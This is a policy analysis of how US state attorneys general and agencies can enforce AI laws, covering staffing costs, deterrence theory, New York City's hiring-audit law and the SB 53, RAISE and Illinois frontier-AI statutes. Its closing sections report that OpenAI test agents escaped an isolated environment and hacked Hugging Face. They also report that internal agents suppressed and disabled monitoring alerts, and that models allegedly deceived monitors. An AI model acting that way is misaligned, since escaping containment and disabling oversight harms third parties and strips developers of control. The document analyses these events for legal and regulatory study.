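The California Department of Justice's request for staff to pursue illegal online gambling gives a rare official estimate of how much work a contested case takes. The department asked for about $1.1 million a year for two deputy attorneys general, a legal secretary and consultants. It expected this team to litigate one to two cases at a time, each lasting around three years, according to Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5. That works out to between half a case and one case per lawyer at a time.

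Virginia's proposed unit would have five lawyers, but they would not spend all their time in court. One would manage the unit, and someone has to answer complaints, advise legislators and deal with companies that settle. The table applies California's ratio under three assumptions.

| How the five lawyers spend their time | Lawyers left for contested AI cases | Cases open at once | New cases a year |
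|---|---|---|---|
| Only on contested AI cases | 5 | 2.5 to 5 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| The equivalent of 1.5 lawyers on management, complaints and advice | 3.5 | 1.8 to 3.5 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| The same, with half the remaining time on privacy and other technology cases | 1.75 | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

The third row is the most realistic, given the unit's remit. At that rate, the unit would bring roughly one new contested AI case every two to three and a half years. If every state had such a unit, together they would bring about 15 to 30 new contested cases a year, against a smaller number of companies, because several states often sue the same one.

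The ratio may be too optimistic for AI. An online casino that calls itself a sweepstakes is fairly easy to recognize, and the dispute is mostly about the law. Proving that a chatbot's suicide protocol was unreasonable takes testing and internal evidence that a company with a large legal budget will contest at every step. But a second case about similar software would go faster than the first.

Settlements take far less lawyer time than contested cases. If an investigation that ends in a settlement takes 1,000 lawyer hours, five lawyers each working 1,800 hours a year could complete nine a year, provided they had no other duties. On California's ratio, a contested case takes 1,800 to 3,600 lawyer hours a year. An office that starts one therefore gives up roughly two to four settlements a year for three years.

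This gives a head of unit a strong reason to settle early, perhaps on weaker terms than the evidence justifies. If the company's lawyers know that the unit already has two cases in court, they can guess that it would rather not start a third. An office can counter this by picking one case that it is willing to take to trial and keeping enough staff free for it, though it then has to leave other complaints alone for a while.

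The cost of a case also matters to an office that hopes to pay for itself. Three years of the gambling team cost about $3.2 million, so a contested case costs between $1.6 million and $3.2 million, depending on whether the team handles two cases or one in that time. New York's companion-chatbot law has a maximum penalty of $15,000 a day, so the office would need to win the maximum for about 105 to 210 days of violation to break even. That is possible against a company that ignored the law for a year, but much less likely against one that fixed its chatbot as soon as the subpoena arrived.

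An office that mainly sues will run short of lawyers first, while one that has to check a stream of reports will run short of technologists. The California department expects cases under AB 56 to need 150 to 300 hours of outside expert work a year in total. If each AI case needed 300 hours from a technologist, one technologist could support six a year. That is more cases than five lawyers could litigate, so a second technologist would add no lawsuits. But reading the yearly safety reports of 50 chatbot operators, at two days each, would take a technologist 800 hours, or almost half the year.

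### Hiring technologists

Virginia proposes to pay a technologist $110,000, a higher salary than four of the unit's five lawyers would get. A state can hardly offer much more without upsetting its own pay scale, but what California expects to pay outside experts suggests that such people can earn far more elsewhere. For social-media cases, California's department budgeted $500 to $1,000 an hour for witnesses with a background in computer science. At those rates, an expert would bill the Virginia technologist's annual salary in 110 to 220 hours, or three to six weeks of full-time work. This comparison overstates what independent experts take home, because they have expenses and idle months, but a gap would remain even after a large correction.

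A state should want its own technologist because an employee provides many more hours of work than outside experts for about the same money. With benefits, the Virginia post would cost $146,300 a year for around 1,800 hours, or about $81 an hour. California set aside $150,000 a year for 150 to 300 hours of outside experts. An employee would also be available to help draft later subpoenas. The office would still need outside experts for some trials, because a company's lawyers will suggest to a jury that the state's own employee is biased, and few generalists can testify about both a hospital's language model and a lender's scoring system.

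Few states had a technologist when JCOTS asked. Colorado's office named Oregon, Massachusetts and Delaware as states that had hired one. Colorado itself had set up a technology unit in January 2025 and was still recruiting a technologist that July. Its advertisement asked for eight years of relevant experience, or a suitable degree and four years, and listed subjects from online advertising and cybersecurity to machine learning. People with those qualifications have other offers, but some will accept less money for the interesting cases and the satisfaction of public service that states can provide.

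An office with a single technologist also depends too heavily on one person. If the technologist leaves in the second year of a three-year case, the lawyers lose the only colleague who knows how the tests were run and why the team discarded some of the results. A replacement can read the notes but may not be able to defend someone else's choices. A second technologist would add $146,300 a year, or about 12%, to the cost of Virginia's proposed unit, and would probably be worth it for that reason alone.

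Lawyers who understand the technology are scarce too. JCOTS found that attorneys with technical experience are "limited" and advised Virginia to hire people who had already practiced in the field. New York is now looking for such lawyers, and California will be too if the requested posts are funded. States that build their units at the same time will therefore compete for these lawyers with one another and with law firms.

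## Whether a rarely enforced law still changes conduct

A technology unit of the size proposed in Virginia would bring roughly one new contested AI case every two to three and a half years. Most violations would therefore never reach a court, and the law would depend mainly on companies obeying it without being sued. Economists and legal scholars have long disagreed about how many companies do that.

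### The deterrence formula

The economist Gary Becker set out the best-known model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). Applied to a company that weighs only money, it predicts compliance when

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the state catches and penalizes a violation, F is the penalty, and G is the company's gain from the violation.

Since July 2023, for example, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job applicants with certain software to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify applicants. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, puts the theoretical maximum for a year at $547,500.

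Suppose the audit and related legal advice cost an employer $50,000 a year. Complying then saves the employer money only if its chance of paying the full penalty is above about 9%. If 1,000 employers are violating the law and the city penalizes five of them a year, the chance is 0.5% and the expected penalty is about $2,700, so an employer that considers only money will skip the audit.

As under the Texas consumer statute, the total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, which Local Law 144 does not specify. If each applicant counts as a separate violation, an employer with 100 applicants a day could owe up to $150,000 a day, or nearly $55 million a year. Even a 0.5% chance of paying that much would justify buying the audit.

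A cure period makes deterrence weaker, because F is zero the first time and the cheapest plan is to wait for the warning.

The formula can also help an office decide how to divide its lawyers' time between contested cases and settlements. Suppose 20 companies are violating New York's companion-chatbot law, which carries a maximum penalty of about $5.5 million a year. Five lawyers with no other duties could start about 1.2 contested cases a year or complete nine settlements. If the office wins every contested case and collects the maximum for a year of violation, each company faces a 6% chance of losing $5.5 million, an expected loss of about $330,000. With nine settlements, each company has a 45% chance of paying one, so settlements deter more if they average above about $730,000. However, a company is unlikely to agree to pay that much unless the office also takes an occasional case to trial.

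### Why companies may comply anyway

Companies also worry about losing business, not only about the fine. A lawsuit is public, and a hospital or school district may drop a supplier that the state has accused of harming patients or children. A company that sells mainly to such customers can lose far more in contracts than in penalties. The threat of bad publicity does little to deter a company that most of its users have never heard of.

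Lawyers also tend to push companies toward compliance. A company's lawyer takes the blame if the state sues but gets little credit if the company skips an audit without consequence. An unclear law can make lawyers more careful, because they can't be certain that it doesn't apply. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), a law firm's paper for employers, warns them not to take quiet enforcement in New York City as a sign of low exposure. The firm has an interest in the warning because it sells compliance advice, but many employers learn what a law requires from such papers.

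Customers can also write compliance into contracts. An employer that needs an audit may ask the vendor of its hiring software to supply the data or commission the audit. A month after Local Law 144 took effect, *Null Compliance* had found 19 audit reports, five of them from software vendors that the law doesn't bind.

The formula may also overstate the effect of large penalties, because it treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million as equal to a 10% chance of losing $500,000. Criminologists have generally found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity does, and something similar is probably true of companies. A startup with $1 million in the bank can't lose $5 million, and the manager who decides to skip an audit may have changed jobs by the time the state sues. If so, a legislature that raises the maximum penalty without paying for more investigators will get less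 deterrence than it expects.

### Persuasion backed by rare sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that good enforcement consists mostly of persuasion. They describe it as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator explains the rules and asks companies to fix problems. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to formal warnings, then fines, and finally criminal charges or the loss of a license. Most cases end near the base because companies know that the regulator can go higher. Ayres and Braithwaite consider it wasteful to start with punishment, because many companies break rules out of ignorance or disorganization and will cooperate less with a regulator that treats them as criminals.

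A follower of Becker would infer from a short list of lawsuits that the probability of punishment is low, and would expect many violations. Ayres and Braithwaite would want to know how many warnings the office sent and what happened to the companies that ignored them.

They still agree with Becker that the regulator must find violations, because persuasion depends on that too. An office that sends 100 warnings and sues twice may have a very effective enforcement pyramid, but companies have no reason to expect help or punishment from an office that does neither. The views differ mainly on what should happen after a regulator finds a violation, and an office with few staff may not reach that stage.

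### The field study of Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, so its law has the longest record of any such rule. Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" without a bias audit and the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The department enforces the law, and rejected applicants cannot sue under it.

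In the field study, 155 students acted as job seekers between October 24 and November 9, 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for audit reports and notices. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct errors.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
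|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both documents.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those employers had to publish an audit, so it's unclear whether 5% is a low rate. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One gives the score 40% of the weight and the résumé and interview 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30% and the interview 40%, so it doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and doesn't have to disclose its decision.

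The researchers use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law. Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 published audits. If the law covered 60% of the 267, those 14 would be about 9% of the covered employers. If it covered 20%, they would be 26%, and if it covered only about 5%, every covered employer would have complied.

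Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. They may be right, but their answers don't settle the matter, because an employer that was knowingly breaking the law would be unlikely to admit it.

The sample also consists mostly of professional jobs, because most of the employers had hired recent Cornell graduates. A warehouse or restaurant chain may use such software quite differently. To protect the students, the researchers did not have them submit applications, so the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The searches took place within five months of the law's start, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

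Even so, the law changed some employers' conduct. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs. Another published an audit with a disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool, apparently out of legal caution. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits. Hardly any of these would exist without the law, and employers published them even though the risk of a penalty was very small, which Becker's formula doesn't explain if it counts only the fine.

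But the employers that published audits may not be those that most needed scrutiny. A bias audit reports impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. A tool that passes 30% of men and 20% of women has a ratio of 0.67 for women. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and calls for a closer look. Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people who audit these tools said that many on the market, possibly most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

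Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias, but publishing a bad ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant build a case under other laws. If publication adds a 1% chance of a $5 million lawsuit, it adds an average of $50,000 to the employer's cost of complying, and the chance of the full city penalty would have to reach about 18% before complying became cheaper than not complying. The $5 million may be too high, since the first federal settlement over biased hiring software, in 2023, was for $365,000. But a smaller figure would still raise the cost of complying, and employers with the most biased tools would have the strongest reason not to publish.

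### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had received very few complaints in that period, according to Cunningham and Witt. The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general hotline. Operators misrouted 75% of the test calls about hiring tools, which never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In one case, the caller was told to complain to the employer.

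A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence of how many employers comply. A working hotline would have helped, but perhaps not much, because few rejected applicants know that software scored them, let alone how much weight the score had.

The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Their firm offers bias audits, so it gains if employers fear enforcement.

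The gap between one and 17 shows how thorough the department's review was. It is not a violation rate, because one company can account for several violations and the department has not confirmed the auditors' findings. All 32 companies had also already published an audit. Their names came from lists compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the review could not have included an employer that had ignored the law completely.

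Part of the failure was that the department didn't consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation about potential violations, although that office was available to help judge tools and audits. The department's reviewers also didn't use the department's own enforcement workbook. An agency with access to technical experts can still miss violations if no procedure requires its staff to consult them.

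The sources disagree on whether the department may look for violations without a complaint. *Null Compliance* said in 2024 that the law gives the department no power to do so, while the auditors concluded that the department may but rarely does. The department's reply supports the auditors' view, since it defended its reliance on complaints by citing limited resources.

The department also said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it receives hardly any complaints and reviews only companies with published audits, so it would be unlikely to see such evidence even if it existed.

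The department agreed to adopt 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will clarify how to file a complaint, track each complaint to its outcome and monitor whether employers renew their audits every year. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a way to find violations without them. Better handling of complaints will raise the chance of enforcement only for employers that someone complains about.

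New York City's record is a poor test of Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, because the city used little persuasion or punishment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection described its policy as an "education-first approach" in testimony on another bill, but the auditors found that it had done minimal outreach on the law. Employers mostly had to rely on their own lawyers' advice.

Enforcement may become much stricter. In September 2026 the department announced a Research and Analytics Division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The mayor also plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450. That month the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash, though it concerned delivery workers' pay rather than hiring software. An employer deciding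 today whether to skip a bias audit has reason to assume a higher p than in 2023, so the low publication rates of the law's first months may not last.

### State privacy laws

About 20 states have general consumer-privacy laws, most of which leave enforcement to the attorney general. By the end of 2025, most of these states had announced no lawsuits or settlements under them. California, Texas and Connecticut accounted for most of the public cases.

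Connecticut's approach looks much like Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Its law took effect in July 2023 and, until the end of 2024, required the AG to give companies 60 days to fix any fixable violation. The office's public reports count the resulting cure notices. In the first six months it sent at least ten and filed no lawsuits under the law, so a list of court cases would have shown no activity.

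Its first settlement under the law was with the ticket marketplace TicketNetwork in July 2025. The office had sent the company a cure notice in November 2023 about a privacy policy that was hard to read and left out some of the rights the law gives consumers. TicketNetwork repeatedly said it had fixed the problems when it had not, and eventually paid $85,000. The sum is small, but other companies can see from the settlement that the office checks whether they have done what they promised.

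California's privacy agency relies more on fines. In 2025 it fined Honda $632,500, the clothing company Todd Snyder $345,178 and the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, in each case partly because the company had made it hard for people to opt out of the sale or sharing of their data. The formula compares the penalty with what the company gained from the violation, not with its total sales, which for Tractor Supply are nearly $15 billion a year. A broken opt-out form may bring a retailer only a modest amount of extra advertising revenue, in which case a fine of $1.35 million could be enough to deter it if the agency caught such violations often. The agency's few public fines suggest that it doesn't yet catch many.

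Texas has the largest settlements. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over face recognition on Facebook, and Google agreed in 2025 to pay $1.375 billion over claims about location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. Texas sued Meta under a biometric-privacy law that allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law had been in force since at least 2009, but the state did not bring a lawsuit under it until it sued Meta in February 2022.

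During those 13 years, the law allowed enormous penalties, but there was almost no chance that the state would impose them. The maximum was $25,000 per person, or $25 billion for a million users. This evidently did not stop Facebook, which, according to the state, captured Texans' face data without proper consent for about a decade. Meta announced in November 2021 that it would end its face-recognition feature. Texas had not yet sued, but Meta had already agreed to pay $650 million to settle a private class action under an Illinois law.

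Google was more careful with at least one product. When it released an app feature in 2018 that matched users' selfies with faces in paintings, it left out Texas and Illinois, presumably because of their biometric laws. Meta kept a central part of its social network running in Texas under the same unenforced law. This fits the formula, since Google gave up very little by withholding the selfie feature and Meta would have given up much more by complying. A rarely enforced law probably works best where companies lose little by complying.

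The settlements presumably made other companies take the Texas law more seriously, but they may not have changed much at the two that paid. Meta had already shut the feature down, and Google said it had long since changed the policies in question.

### What a count of cases measures

When a law produces few public cases, the enforcing office may be neglecting it, companies may be obeying it, or the office may be settling matters privately. Virginia's privacy law makes these explanations especially hard to tell apart, because the attorney general's office can disclose little about violations that companies fix during the cure period. The public record could look the same whether the office had secured 40 such fixes last year or none.

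Counts by outsiders have the opposite problem, since they can include much more than cases. *Privacy, Security + AI Enforcement Report* (2026), by Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm that defends companies in such matters, covers 307 state enforcement activities from 2020 through April 2026. These include lawsuits, settlements, consent orders, investigative subpoenas, sweeps (in which regulators look at many companies at once) and stated priorities, including published guidance and advisories. An AG's advisory on AI and a successful two-year lawsuit can therefore each add one to the total.

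The firm's count excludes seven actions from before 2020 and 37 that North Carolina filed on a single day in August 2025 against companies that carry robocalls. Including them would bring the total to 351. The firm had good reason to drop the robocall cases, which would have distorted the ranking of states, but they show how much one state's filings on one day can change a national total.

The firm counted 31 actions in 2022 and 43 in the first four months of 2026, a pace of about 130 for the year. The rise is about fourfold, so state offices are almost certainly doing more than they were, but some of the growth may come from guidance on new laws or from the firm's better coverage of recent years. Of the 43 actions in 2026, 12 concerned AI. At that rate there would be 36 AI actions in the year, fewer than one per state, and an unknown share would be policy announcements, which no company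 has to answer in court.

The settlement sums depend just as much on what the firm includes. Its total is $195.8 million without outliers. The Texas settlements with Meta and Google come to almost $2.8 billion, about 14 times as much, so estimating what a typical company risks requires a different figure from estimating the worst case.

An office could better find out whether a law works by checking companies at random. If it picked 100 companies that a law clearly covers and found violations at 30, the true rate would probably lie between about 22% and 40%. It could repeat the check a year later, after sending warnings or winning a case, and see whether the rate had fallen. One investigator could do this in a few weeks for a duty that companies must meet on their websites, such as publishing a privacy policy or a suicide protocol. Checking compliance with Local Law 144 would take longer,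 because the investigator would first have to make each employer explain how it uses its software.

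## What monitoring a frontier developer takes and what state law provides

Anyone can check online whether a company has published a privacy policy or a suicide protocol. But a frontier developer does most of its safety work internally, often on unreleased models, and outsiders see little beyond what the company chooses to describe. Monitoring such a developer continuously requires access and skills that few state enforcement offices have.

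### Four tasks

Suppose a developer reports that its newest model refused 99% of test requests for help with a biological weapon. The state has to receive that report, check whether it is true, judge whether a 99% refusal rate is good enough, and punish the developer if it has broken the law.

Receiving the report requires a secure channel, someone to log it, and enough technical knowledge to tell whether it is urgent. Someone also has to be on duty at night and on weekends.

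To check a test result that a company reports, the state needs to see the test requests, the model's answers and a record of which version of the model the company tested. Ideally it would repeat part of the test itself. Machine-learning engineers who have run such tests know what to look for, such as whether a company ran the test five times with slightly different settings and reported only the best result. The engineers also need a legal right to see the records, because an outsider can't reconstruct them.

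A safeguard can be weak even if the company reports its refusal rate accurately. If the model refuses 99% of requests and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99^100). Judging how much that matters takes a biologist to assess how useful the answers would be and a security engineer to estimate how soon the company would notice the user. They also need an agreed standard for how much risk is too much, because without one they can only offer opinions on whether the safeguard is adequate.

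Punishing a breach is the task an attorney general's office knows best. The work requires trial lawyers and expert witnesses to prove that the developer broke a duty in the statute, and showing that the developer was careless may not be enough.

### Three statutes on one template

California enacted SB 53, the first state law on frontier developers, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template.

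The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define their main terms in almost the same words. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

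Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
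- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework, a document that explains how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased models, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

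| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief that it occurred | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
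| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and AG |
| Who may sue for the main penalties | AG only | AG | AG only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
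| State's first report on incidents | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

The incident deadlines also start from different events. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only once an incident has definitely taken place, whereas New York's legislative leaders secured a requirement to report once a company reasonably believes one has occurred. Suppose an engineer finds worrying logs on a Monday and the company confirms the incident 11 days later. If the logs justified a reasonable belief, New York's deadline would be that Thursday. California's would fall 26 days after the engineer saw the logs, provided that "discovery" in its law means confirmation.

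All three penalty clauses apply only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold and hid an incident would break the law but face no penalty under those clauses. An AG might still be able to sue the company under a general consumer-protection statute.

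### What state bodies must do

| Task | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Required | Required | Required |
| Check that they are true | No duty | No duty | No duty on the state; the developer must hire an independent auditor each year from 2028 |
| Judge whether safeguards suffice | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Punish breaches | AG may sue | AG may sue; receiving office may fine developers that don't register | AG may sue; receiving agency may fine developers that don't register |

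The statutes require the receiving offices to "review" developers' incident reports but don't specify what a review involves, so an official who reads a report and files it has probably complied. Reviewing reports from the public is optional.

The statutes require the offices to set up a confidential channel for the summaries of risk from internal use and to limit who has access, but none requires anyone to read the summaries. They may be the state's earliest warning, because they can cover models that a company is using before release. In California, the developer may replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by notifying the state, while in New York and Illinois the receiving office must agree.

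Illinois comes closest to requiring a check. Under its act, an auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements on frameworks, disclosures and truthful statements. The state must receive a redacted copy of the report, but the act doesn't require an official to evaluate it. The act also doesn't set a minimum level of safety for the auditor to apply.

Legislators had considered stronger provisions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists yearly independent audits and a 72-hour reporting deadline among the provisions California left out of SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The audits would have helped to check developers' claims. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have prohibited deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final act omits that standard,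 which would have required someone to judge whether safeguards were sufficient.

### The receiving offices

California's Office of Emergency Services usually deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, so it should be good at receiving urgent messages and alerting other agencies. SB 53 requires it to build two systems, one for developers and the public to report incidents and one for large developers to submit their confidential summaries.

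Staffing a desk around the clock takes about five employees working 1,800 hours a year each. Only two posts were requested for this work, so urgent reports would have to go through the office's existing duty staff. Two people could read a few companies' reports, but they could hardly test the claims in them as well. The office's first yearly report is due on January 1, 2027. It must anonymize and aggregate the incidents, so it may contain very little if there were only one or two.

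California's AG does not automatically receive the incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may send them to "appropriate state agencies" but doesn't have to. New York's office must consider sending reports to the AG. Illinois developers must send theirs to both the emergency agency and the AG, and both must review them. The Illinois arrangement seems best for enforcement, since the AG doesn't depend on another agency to notice a possible violation.

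SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule requires no report to California. The state could therefore stop receiving incident reports. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if the rule also required independent audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

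The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the attorney general see each developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the final version, developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead.

The act doesn't set the size of this office, but it requires the department to charge large developers a share of the full cost of administering the law. This fee should make the office's budget more secure than that of California's SB 53 posts, which depend on the state's General Fund. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the dedicated, fee-funded office as an advantage over California's law. If the office had ten employees at $250,000 each, the cost per post that California estimated for SB 69, it would cost $2.5 million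 a year, or about $312,500 for each of eight developers paying equal shares. Illinois has a similar fee.

Each large developer must give the New York office a statement that names its main owners and three contacts, and must renew it at least every two years. The office may fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file, and must publish a list of those that have filed. That list will help show how many companies a state would have to monitor.

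The New York office can also write regulations, and this power may matter more than any of its duties. The act suggests that the office could require more information after an incident or require developers to send it their frameworks. Without a rule requiring developers to send their frameworks, staff would have to work from the public versions, from which developers may remove trade secrets and security details. The act gives the office no express power to inspect a developer's systems, so a rule requiring detailed test records would probably be the nearest substitute, though the office may decide not to write one.

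### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left an isolated environment, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company later called it a "warning shot".

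Only California's law was in force at the time, but the answer would have been the same in New York and Illinois because the three statutes share one definition of a "critical safety incident", the event a developer must report. The definition covers four kinds of event.

**Tampering with or theft of model weights.** Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how the trained model behaves, is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The accounts of the attack mention no injuries, so it does not qualify, even if the agents accessed weights.

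**Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.** The agents' conduct seems to fit the definition of catastrophic risk, since they carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded OpenAI's control, but the harm was too small. The statute defines the risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so the more natural reading is that it materializes when harm of that size occurs. An AG could argue that the risk materialized when the attack began, even though the damage turned out to be limited, but that reading is difficult to defend. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the damage.

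**Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI lost control of the agents, but apparently nobody was hurt.

**Deception of the developer.** A frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring is reportable even if it causes no injury. This is the closest fit, but a state would have to prove, among other things, that the agents deceived OpenAI, since a model can escape through a flaw in its environment without deceiving anyone. In its lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", but the Associated Press quotes this as a description of the company's models in general.

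The state would also have to overcome an exception for evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI could argue that the exception applies because the agents were in a test. The state could answer that "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, which a test of hacking skill isn't designed to elicit. The state's reading seems better. The state would also have to show that the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI has made that easier to argue by saying that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

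The incident was therefore probably not reportable, unless OpenAI's records show deception. Pho (2026) also concludes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover it, and reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls this a mistake. If OpenAI filed a report anyway, the public might not know, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law.

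A later disclosure may fit the definition better. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were apparently doing internal work rather than being tested, so OpenAI would have more difficulty invoking the exception for evaluations. The duty to report would then depend on whether the agents used deception and how much the episode showed about catastrophic risk.

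Three of the four kinds of reportable event require harm that has already happened, so an autonomous attack on another company can go unreported if it ends before anyone is hurt. A state trying to prevent a catastrophe would want to hear about near misses most of all. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses to help prevent accidents.

Whether or not the Hugging Face incident was reportable under SB 53, OpenAI would have violated the law if its framework promised a safeguard that the company did not use. A misleading statement about the safeguard could also be a violation. To find out, someone would have to compare the framework with the company's test records. When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on general law against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

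Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to change SB 53. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face incident. But developers would be monitoring their own models, so the state would still need a way to check whether they did it properly.

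### The criticism that nobody verifies the reports

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group expects such a law to catch only fairly egregious violations.

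The group also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for the promises a developer makes in its framework. A developer could in effect write that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop a promise later by publishing a new version of the framework, though the statute requires it to provide a justification within 30 days. SB 53 itself would not require a developer to reduce a serious risk it found in a model already on the market, though the developer's own framework might.

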